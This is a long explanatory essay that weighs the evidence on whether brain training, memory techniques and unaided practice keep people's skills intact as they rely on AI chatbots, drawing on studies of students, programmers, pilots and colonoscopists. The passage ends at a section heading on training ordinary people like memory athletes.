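# Can mental training keep people competitive with AI and resistant to its influence?

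## What is the case for mental training in a world with AI?

Mental training is any deliberate practice meant to improve thinking, including computer programs that drill memory and attention, the techniques of competitive memorisers, courses in reasoning, and meditation. The spread of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has given it a new rationale. Some neuroscientists, educators and forum writers now argue that people who let AI do their thinking will lose the ability to do it themselves and will accept too readily what it tells them, and that training can prevent both.

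The worry that mental aids weaken thinking is older than AI. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or a satellite navigator. The writer Nicholas Carr asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid, and Cash, Kelly and colleagues asked the same question about language models in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026). Writing took over some of the work of memory, and navigation devices took over some of the work of finding the way, but AI may be different because it can take over reasoning, planning and evaluation. The Center for BrainHealth, a research centre at the University of Texas at Dallas, makes this point in its white paper *Brain Health in the Age of AI* (2026). It also compares mental training to the gyms people built after labour-saving machines made them sedentary.

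### Knowledge as a check on the machine

*The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the case. The engineering educator Barbara Oakley, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues discuss what people need to have in their own heads to judge a machine's output.

Oakley and colleagues' central example is a calculator that shows 500 after someone types 5 × 10. A person who knows the multiplication tables expects 50, so 500 is a surprise. Neuroscientists call the gap between what the brain expected and what it got a prediction error. Dopamine neurons respond to it, and the person looks again and finds the mistake. A person who never learned the tables has no particular expectation, so 500 doesn't surprise them. Oakley and colleagues imagine a nurse in that position, who mistypes a number and gives a patient ten times the right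 dose without noticing.

Oakley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. People who built up knowledge before chatbots arrived can evaluate an answer, refine the question and catch inaccuracies. People who are still learning may mistake a fluent answer for their own understanding, and so never do the mental work that would have let them judge it. The proposed remedy is to memorise the basics of a subject until they come automatically, and to practise regularly without aids, as pilots still practise flying by hand despite having an autopilot. AI can then give hints or check work. Oakley and colleagues call their goal "augmentation without atrophy", and do not want anyone to give up the technology.

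The mechanism is plausible, but the nurse is an illustration, not the result of a study. To save the patient, the nurse needed to know the multiplication tables, which would not help if an AI misread a chest scan. The example is therefore a good argument for learning things, but a much weaker one for exercises meant to improve memory in general.

Oakley and colleagues also point to a reversal in IQ scores across whole populations. Scores rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. They then began to fall in several rich countries among people born after the mid-1970s, in Norway by up to seven points a generation. Oakley and colleagues connect the fall with schools' move away from memorisation and the arrival of calculators, computers and the internet, though they grant that a correlation in time does not establish a cause. The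 reversal began decades before chatbots, so it isn't direct evidence about AI. They also report that in France the largest drops were in vocabulary, comprehension and general knowledge, while memory span did not change. These figures suggest that people knew less but could hold as much in mind as before.

### Abilities that grow and shrink with use

Torkel Klingberg, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, makes a bolder argument, one about people's underlying mental capacities and not just what they know. He studies working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind for seconds while using them. Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head uses it to remember the 15 from the units while adding the tens.

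In Cogmed's *Does AI Erode Our Cognitive Abilities?*, Klingberg argues from plasticity, the brain's tendency to change with the demands on it. An extra year of schooling raises IQ by roughly two points, and he says that training working memory increases its capacity and helps children learn mathematics. If challenge builds these abilities, he reasons, a lack of challenge should weaken them, just as astronauts lose strength without exercise. People who hand their mental effort to AI should therefore expect some decline.

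Klingberg acknowledges that this is a prediction. He writes that the data that would confirm it for AI "are not yet in", and he criticises the experiment that other proponents rely on most. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. When people from the ChatGPT group later wrote a fourth essay unaided, their brain connectivity was lower than that of the people who had worked unaided from the start. But only nine people remained in that part of the study, and no comparison group wrote a fourth essay unaided, so boredom or familiarity might explain the difference. The Center for BrainHealth is less cautious than Klingberg and presents the same experiment as "measured, visible, neurological change".

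He also has a financial interest in the answer. Cogmed, whose website carries the article, sells working-memory training to families, clinics and schools. Klingberg is its Chief Scientific Officer and part-owner, according to the Klingberg Lab's biography page, *Torkel Klingberg, MD, PhD*. He and his doctoral student Helena Westerberg developed the program for children with ADHD. KI Innovations (2020), which supported the start-up, reports that the company began in 2001 and that the education business Pearson bought it in 2010. Pearson has not owned it since March 2019. One of the trials Klingberg cites in support of training, by Berger and colleagues, tested Cogmed's program, according to Cogmed's summary of the research. His stake doesn't make him wrong, but trials run by people with no stake in the product should count for more.

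Cash and colleagues would dispute his starting point. They separate skills, which are learned behaviours such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which serve many skills. People acquire and keep skills through practice, so offloading the practice will almost certainly do harm. But they describe basic abilities as "stubbornly resistant to substantial change". Their main evidence is that in years of research, cognitive training mostly produced improvements specific to the trained tasks.

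This is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, and it complicates the case for brain training. If Klingberg is right, AI threatens people's basic abilities and training can build them up. If Cash and colleagues are right, those abilities are fairly safe from AI, but for the same reason training can do little for them. A proponent of training might accept the threat from Klingberg's account and dismiss Cash and colleagues' pessimism about training, but that combination needs its own evidence. It is coherent, because an ability could resist being pushed above its normal level and still decline through long neglect. Cash and colleagues leave some room for this, since they accept that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities and regard the effects of offloading over many years, or in early childhood, as unknown.

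### What counts as a gain

To settle that disagreement, researchers have to distinguish better memory from better scores on the training exercises, which is difficult. *No Medication for My Child!*, a study of treatments for ADHD, describes Cogmed, a computer program that has children memorize the positions of objects in a grid, or strings of letters and digits, for an hour a day, five days a week, for five weeks. The children get better at these exercises, but researchers also need to find out what else they get better at.

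Near transfer is improvement on untrained tasks that closely resemble the trained one. A child who has practised with grids might do better on a span board, where an examiner taps a series of blocks and the child repeats it. Far transfer is improvement on abilities only loosely related to the training, as when the same child gets better marks in mathematics. Researchers have often looked for far transfer to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without using learned knowledge. A typical test is Raven's matrices, in which a person works out which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. The review *ADHD Rehabilitation through Video Gaming* describes one of Klingberg's early trials, which had 14 participants and reported gains on both the span board and Raven's matrices. Results like this started the long dispute over whether memory training makes people more intelligent.

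Scores can also rise for reasons other than training. People do better the second time they take a test, and they may try harder if they expect to have improved. To account for this, an active control group does some other plausible activity, so that both groups have the same expectations and get the same attention. In a later Klingberg trial with 53 children, the comparison group did exercises that were too easy to challenge working memory. *A Systematic Review of Commercial Cognitive Training Devices*, a survey of products that athletes might use, cites several Cogmed studies with this kind of design as the best examples of active controls it found. However, participants whose exercises never get harder may still guess which group they are in.

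Klingberg's own group has tried to separate learning the task from gaining capacity by fitting a statistical model to data from 1,300 children in an eight-week program. The Klingberg Lab reports that an early, task-specific improvement levelled off on the third day on average and accounted for 44 per cent of the total gain. A slower improvement continued after that, which the group interprets as growth in capacity. So even on the account most favourable to training, a little under half of the gain came from children getting used to the exercises. A model of training data can't show by itself whether the rest makes any difference outside the program.

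### Keeping skills, competing and resisting influence

Proponents of mental training want at least three different things, though they tend to speak of "strong minds" or "brain health" as a single goal. A method could achieve one and do nothing for the others.

The most modest aim of mental training is to keep the skills people already have. A pilot who still flies by hand, for example, wants to be as good next year as this year, and whether the pilot succeeds doesn't depend on how well the autopilot flies.

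Competing is harder to define, because proponents disagree about who the competitor is. The Center for BrainHealth predicts that once everyone has the same tools, the "competitive differentiator" will be "who has the strongest brain", so the contest is among people who all use AI. The World Economic Forum's *The Human Advantage* (2026), written with the consultancy McKinsey's health institute, also says competitiveness will depend on combining human and machine strengths, and it explicitly rejects the idea of humans against AI. It recommends that countries invest in "brain capital", which is much broader than mental training because it includes treating depression and dementia as well as thinking skills.

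Some writers on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in reasoning and AI risk, see mental training as a way to keep up with AI. *Rationality Research Report*, one of the more cautious posts, describes six weeks spent designing a personal training program for thinking, in the hope of getting more and better hours of work on catastrophic risks. Others on the forum make a much stronger claim, that human cognition has to develop in step with AI. They argue that an AI system with a lasting memory of its users will come to predict them far better than they can predict it, and that people will lose control over their own choices unless they raise their mental powers at a similar pace, through guided introspection and demanding new experiences. This claim is supported by personal experience, not published research. It also sets an unusual standard of success, since a person could improve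 every year and still fall further behind because AI improves faster.

Resisting AI's influence is a separate matter. *In the Race to Build Smarter AI* (BaKosh, 2026), an opinion piece for American educators, recommends a few minutes of mindfulness practice in every classroom every day so that students have the attention, memory and discernment to recognise when AI is wrong. BaKosh discloses that her company does this work, and the Center for BrainHealth has also developed a training program, so Klingberg is not the only advocate with training to offer. An AI system might also set out to persuade someone, and it is not obvious that the ability to recognise errors helps people resist deliberate persuasion.

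There is some reason to think that offloading memory exposes people to manipulation. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers had to memorise a list of words and could type them out as an aid. The researchers secretly added a word to the stored list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. People evidently trust a record they believe is their own, and someone who controls the record can exploit that trust. But the experiment doesn't show that memory exercises would have helped, and being suspicious of stored lists might have worked just as well.

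### The five claims

Put together, the full case for mental training in a world with AI comes to five claims:

1. Using AI weakens people's own skills.
2. Training improves the ability that people train.
3. The gain spreads from there to broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence.
4. Those broad abilities protect people against influence by AI.
5. The gain is large enough to matter.

Some of these claims are more controversial than others. Early trials with students and doctors give some support to the claim that AI use weakens skill, and hardly anyone doubts that people get better at what they practise. Most of the scientific dispute is about whether those gains spread to broad abilities. Not every aim depends on all of the claims. Someone who only wants to keep a skill can ignore broad abilities. Someone who wants an edge over colleagues would have a reason to train even if AI did no harm,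 provided that the gains were broad and large. Only someone who hopes that general brain training will guard them against persuasion by AI also needs broad abilities to be protective.

An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. Test makers scale IQ so that one standard deviation is 15 points. If a trained group averages 103 and a control group 100, the effect size is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A gain of 0.2 would lift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. It equals a decade of the Flynn effect at its old pace, or a year and a half of school by Klingberg's figure.

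A gain of three IQ points would be respectable for five weeks of exercises, if it were real and lasted, but it might not help anyone notice a false statement from a chatbot. The conversion to IQ points also makes sense only when the outcome is an intelligence test, so it doesn't apply to a gain of 0.2 in remembering digits. Brain measurements need even more caution. The Center for BrainHealth reports that its training raised blood flow in the brain by 7.9 per cent in healthy adults, but that doesn't measure how much better any of them could think.

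Training the needed skill directly avoids the most disputed claim. The nurse can practise dose calculations, and a person worried about manipulation can study the techniques that manipulators use. Neither has to rely on gains from an hour of remembering grid positions carrying over. Cash and colleagues' view supports this approach, since they hold that skills are what people stand to lose and also what practice reliably builds. The drawback is that people have to know in advance which skills they will need. They now ask AI about tax, medicine, law and their marriages, and nobody can practise for all of it. Training a broad ability would cover the cases no one had prepared for, which is why it still appeals to people despite the discouraging evidence on transfer.

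## Does using AI weaken people's own skills, and what kind of practice prevents it?

In experiments, people who let AI do a task they are still learning tend to learn less, and people who have just had answers on demand do somewhat worse when they have to work without them. There is much less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have. The case for mental training starts from a broader claim, that using AI makes people worse at doing things for themselves, which the experiments only partly support.

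Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine to do it. A student who gets through a course with ChatGPT and then fails the exam has not been deskilled, because that student never had the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes a related point that if people who practised with AI score lower than people who practised alone, they have missed out on some learning but may be no worse than when they started. To show a loss, researchers have to test people before and after the practice.

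### A few minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States to find out what happens when people get used to AI help and then lose it. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which progressed from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone.

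The AI group did better while it had help, but on the last three problems it solved 57 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the control group (an effect size of 0.45). It also skipped more of those problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpreted skipping as a decision to stop trying.

The 17-point gap is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded people from the analysis. They dropped those who had failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions. Someone who was bad at fractions would fail this check in the control group but could pass it in the AI group by copying answers from the sidebar. Together with a test of attention, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the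 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of its own.

Liu and colleagues point this out, and designed their second experiment to fix it. In that experiment, 667 people first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen at the same moment. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent, an effect size of 0.20. This gap was about two-thirds smaller than in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

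The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, the American college admissions test. People who had used AI for five questions answered 76 per cent of the next three correctly and skipped 8 per cent. People who had worked alone throughout answered 89 per cent correctly and skipped 1 per cent. The effect was larger than in the second experiment, but the analysis covered only 168 people.

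The effect seems to be real and is probably small to moderate. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working it out alone feel unusually slow. Part of the gap may simply reflect practice, because the control group had just done a set of fraction problems by hand. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

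#### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 per cent said they hadn't used it. People who asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. This difference doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers aren't, because people chose how to use the assistant.

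But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose hints may have been more able or more motivated to begin with. The people who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. The assistant can't have improved the skills of people who never used it, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The same could be true of those who chose hints. The groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems at the beginning, but easy problems can't show who will struggle with hard ones. Liu and colleagues say that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

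#### A trial that found no harm

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no harm after people lost access to AI. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria, and a report with text, a figure and a table, then asked them to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies, by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more.

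Everyone then had to explain the root cause of the problem in their own words without AI, as if their boss had asked, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material, also without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the control group, and the less educated did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

However, these questions were about the same business problem, so someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis a minute earlier only had to remember it. Cruces and colleagues write that gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning" because nobody had to solve a new problem. Liu and colleagues did set new problems, so the two results are compatible. People can finish an AI session knowing the answer to the question they asked and still do no better, or slightly worse, on the next one.

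The incentives also differed. People in Argentina could earn supermarket vouchers for good answers, including on the follow-up questions, whereas Liu's participants earned the same whatever they did. People might give up less than Liu's participants did if success mattered to them.

Among people who had asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent longer than usual on the task scored 0.73 on the follow-up (in standard deviations), while those who spent less time scored 0.07. Their original replies had been about equally good. As with hints, people chose how long to spend, so the extra time may reflect diligence as well as improve understanding.

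### Learning something new with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions covering some 15 per cent of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal.

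GPT Base raised students' scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent. When they later took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Students who practised with GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm.

This is better evidence for hints than Liu's, because the researchers chose which version each student got. It still can't show that hints alone made the difference, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. Removing the harm also doesn't mean that GPT Tutor taught students more than their textbooks did.

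AI help doesn't have to harm learning, and people can learn more with it than with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on algebra or statistics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People who had ChatGPT's help learned more than people who had none, and the researchers found no significant difference in learning between the ChatGPT and tutor groups.

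Adults learning at work seem to face the same problem as the Turkish students. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them and is used to run several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group without AI 67 per cent, an effect size of 0.74, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

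The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. If so, programmers who use AI get less practice in the skill they need to check its work.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

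| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
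| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as those without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. An average of 86 per cent from two people is very weak evidence. The four programmers in the lowest-scoring group did make an effort. They asked a lot of questions and took the longest, but they left the AI to work out what was wrong.

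Trials like these are also hard to run because some participants cheat. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cruces and colleagues estimated that 13 per cent of their control group had used outside AI. Undetected cheating makes the two groups more alike, so the effect of AI is harder to measure.

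### Months and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and even the Turkish trial involved only six hours of practice. People worry about the effects of years of AI use, and researchers have to study those through records of what students do in ordinary life.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems with graph problems. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that runs ALEKS. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students were simply getting faster, or the platform had changed, both types should have been affected.

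After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, dropping 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3 per cent among high-school students, by 9 per cent among middle-school students, and hardly at all among fifth-graders, who are about ten. College students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised ones.

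Spending less time isn't necessarily a problem if students learn as much. To check whether they do, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at supervised tests of whether college students remembered earlier material. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 70 per cent of students used to get a question right, about 64 per cent would now. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anything from 2 to 44 per cent. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help.

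The researchers did not observe anyone using a chatbot, so the link to chatbots is an inference, though a fairly convincing one. It concerns students who learned less than earlier students did, so the averages could fall without anyone losing a skill.

Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose, but their closed-book exam marks fell and they later did worse in entrance exams. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate assumes that without it they would have progressed like the students who hadn't yet adopted it. Students often turn to a chatbot because they have started to struggle, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

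Surveys are even weaker evidence. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that argues AI is causing "thinking atrophy", cites a survey of 666 people in which those who offloaded more of their thinking scored much lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.75). That may mean only that people who find thinking hard offload more of it. The submission also cites research in which people who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had somewhat worse spatial memory (a correlation of about −0.2). A follow-up found that heavier users also declined faster. This is closer to evidence of loss because researchers tested the same people twice, but they didn't assign anyone to use satellite navigation, and people whose sense of direction is fading have good reason to use it.

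### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now draw a box on the screen around possible adenomas. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

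Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

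But other things may have changed at the same time, and the study had no group of centres without AI for comparison. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, both of which affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, warns in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients may still have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Zhou also notes that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could greatly affect what the doctors found.

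The doctors may have missed more because they were busier, and so more tired or hurried. The study included 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, and the second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, quotes the researchers as surprised that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. Some of that would happen by chance, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

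The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, about six per 100 examinations. If they were missing more growths, these were mostly the less serious ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists this as the only study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors it was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among less experienced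 doctors it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but there was almost no change after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Perhaps people look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. That would be a much milder problem than a lasting loss of skill.

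Other explanations are possible. AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones, which may be where the Polish doctors' decline occurred. Two studies with a total of 32 doctors can't settle whether AI deskills experts, but they make a large and permanent loss of skill after a few months look unlikely.

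### Brain scans and falling IQ scores

Two other findings often cited to argue that AI is making people less intelligent are not good evidence for it. One comes from the MIT Media Lab's essay-writing experiment, "Your Brain on ChatGPT", which recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). People writing with ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated. They also felt less ownership of their essays and couldn't accurately recall what they had written.

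Weaker connectivity during the writing is unsurprising, because ChatGPT was doing part of the work. People use their leg muscles less in a lift than on the stairs, but that doesn't show that their legs have become weaker. The claim about lasting harm rests on the later unaided essay, which only nine people wrote. *Cognitive Debt* takes its title from this result and describes "persistent underengagement", though it concedes that the sample was small and the people who stayed to the end may have been unusual.

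Even in a larger experiment, a difference in connectivity wouldn't show a difference in how well people write or think. The finding about recall is more useful. It fits the results from students and programmers, which also show that people remember little of work they didn't do.

The other finding is a fall in IQ scores, which Oakley and her colleagues link partly to offloading. The first people affected turned 18 in the mid-1990s, before Google or ChatGPT existed.

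Older forms of offloading could have contributed, since calculators were common by then. But so could changes in teaching, in how much people read, or in how seriously young people take the tests. National averages don't show who relied on calculators. To show that offloading contributed, researchers would need to find that scores fell furthest among the people who offloaded most.

In the French figures, knowledge fell but memory span didn't, which gives some reason to doubt that offloading has damaged basic abilities. If handing over memory tasks had weakened memory itself, span should be one of the first measures to fall. IQ trends also compare different generations at a similar age, so if offloading is part of the cause, it is because later generations learned less, not because adults lost abilities they once had. AI could well make that worse, given its apparent effect on exam results,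 but today's IQ trends can't show whether it has.

### Practice that preserves a skill

For decades, airline pilots have had machines that can do much of their job. Trattner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that flying skills deteriorated in automated cockpits when pilots rarely practised them. Cognitive skills, such as navigating and remembering procedures, suffered most.

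To keep their skills, people need to practise the part of the task that the machine has taken over, which often involves working out what to do. A pilot who steers by hand along a route the computer has planned gets practice at steering but none at navigation. Similarly, a programmer who types every line but asks AI to find every bug gets no practice at debugging.

The best-supported advice for people who are still learning is to ask for hints instead of answers. The evidence comes from the Turkish trial, in which researchers assigned students to a tutor that gave hints, and not just from the observation that people who like hints do well. But the advice is hard to follow. When Liu and colleagues let people use an assistant however they liked, most asked for the answer. Software that withholds the solution is likely to work better than relying on learners to ask for hints, at least for students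 who can't open another chatbot.

Attempting a task before asking for help is also sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have learned from errors that they fixed on their own, and people who attempt a task can see which part they don't understand. But none of these trials told one group of AI users to try first and another to ask first. Trattner has proposed a similar experiment for fact-checking, in which an AI presents evidence and asks for the user's judgement before it gives a verdict. The two programmers who had AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood are a small reason to think that the order may not matter, as long as people do the thinking at some point.

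Recalling from memory, which psychologists call retrieval practice, has much older support from research on learning unrelated to AI. Rereading a chapter is easier than closing the book and writing down everything you remember, and it can produce better results in the short run, but recalling usually leads to better memory later on. Trattner cites Roediger and Karpicke's 2006 work on this point. A person who has just had something explained by a chatbot can close the window and write out the explanation to find out what they haven't learned yet.

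That research is also a reason for caution about the AI trials, because methods that look good immediately can look bad a week later, and vice versa. Liu, Cruces, Shen and their colleagues all tested people within minutes. A trial that tested people a month after they worked with hints, with answers or unaided would be more informative than several more trials that stop after an hour.

The obvious way to keep existing skills is to practice them regularly without AI. The pilots' experience supports this, because the skills that faded were the ones they seldom used. But nobody has established how much practice people need, and the Polish study suggests that a little may not be enough. The doctors in that study did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If their skills really declined, they did so despite more unaided practice than most people who use AI at work are likely to get.

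One possible reason is that doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma, so the unaided examinations gave them practice at looking but no feedback on what they had overlooked. A programmer, by contrast, finds out at once when code crashes. Unaided practice may therefore need a way to check the result, such as working through a case alone before switching on the AI to check for anything missed.

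## What does memory training improve, and why do the gains stay close to the task?

Memory training can produce very large gains, but almost always on the kind of material people practised. One student learned to repeat 79 digits after hearing them once, while his memory for letters stayed ordinary. Brain training could protect people from AI only if its gains extended far beyond the practised material.

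Memory techniques turn material into a form that is easier to remember. Drills make people repeat a demanding exercise that gets harder as they improve, without teaching them a technique.

### The method of loci

The best-known technique is the method of loci (Latin for "places"), or memory palace, which Greek and Roman orators used to memorise speeches. A person picks a familiar route, such as the way into their home, and imagines one item at each stop. To recall the list, they walk the route again in their mind and picture the item at each stop.

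The first two images in this shopping list come from *Using Virtual Reality to Assess and Promote Transfer of Memory Training*, a trial with older adults who had memory complaints. The other two continue in the same way:

1. Lemons, at the front door: the door handle has turned into a lemon.
2. Milk, at the bench in the hall: milk pours off the bench like a waterfall.
3. Eggs, on the stairs: an egg sits on every step and crunches underfoot.
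4. Soap, in the kitchen: the floor is so soapy that you skid across it.

The person already knows the route, so they only have to link each item to a place on it, and the route supplies the order. Ondřej (2025), in *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, pooled trials in which people recalled a list in order soon after learning it. People who used the method did better than people who repeated the items to themselves, which is a weak strategy to compare against. The effect size was 0.88, meaning an average user would beat about 81 per cent of the repeaters. Ondřej rates the evidence as low or very low in quality, mainly because many of the studies had a high risk of bias, so the true figure could be quite different.

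### From 7 digits to 79

In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson remembers Steve Faloon, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate in the late 1970s, as a thoroughly typical student. Ericsson and his colleague William Chase read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits, up from 7, as Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

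Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, worked out how Faloon did it, partly by asking him after every attempt what he had been thinking. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he told them he had reached his limit. On the fifth his score jumped, and he mentioned for the first time that he was turning digits into running times. Faloon was a keen long-distance runner, and to him 3492 was 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups of digits don't work as times, so he later added ages and dates. 896 became a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 was near the end of the Second World War. Another volunteer, who never found a system like this, barely improved and soon quit.

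People can be wrong about how they think, so Chase and Ericsson tested Faloon's explanation. When they gave him digits that couldn't be running times, his span fell from about 16 to 13, even though he found ways to convert some of them into times. When every group could be a running time, his span rose from about 15 to between 19 and 20.

After three months of practice, they also tested him on consonants. He could repeat about six, which is normal, because his method of remembering digits as running times didn't work for letters.

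Even with digits, Faloon never learned to hold more separate things in mind. He almost always grouped the digits in threes and fours, and he could rarely keep more than three or four groups in order. Four groups of four make only 16 digits, so to remember more he had to combine the groups into larger ones. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a group that works as a single unit. Faloon's chunks held more than a beginner's, and he was storing them in long-term memory. By the end of the study he could recall over 90 per cent of the digits from an hour's session, whereas most people would remember almost none.

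### Training ordinary people like memory athletes

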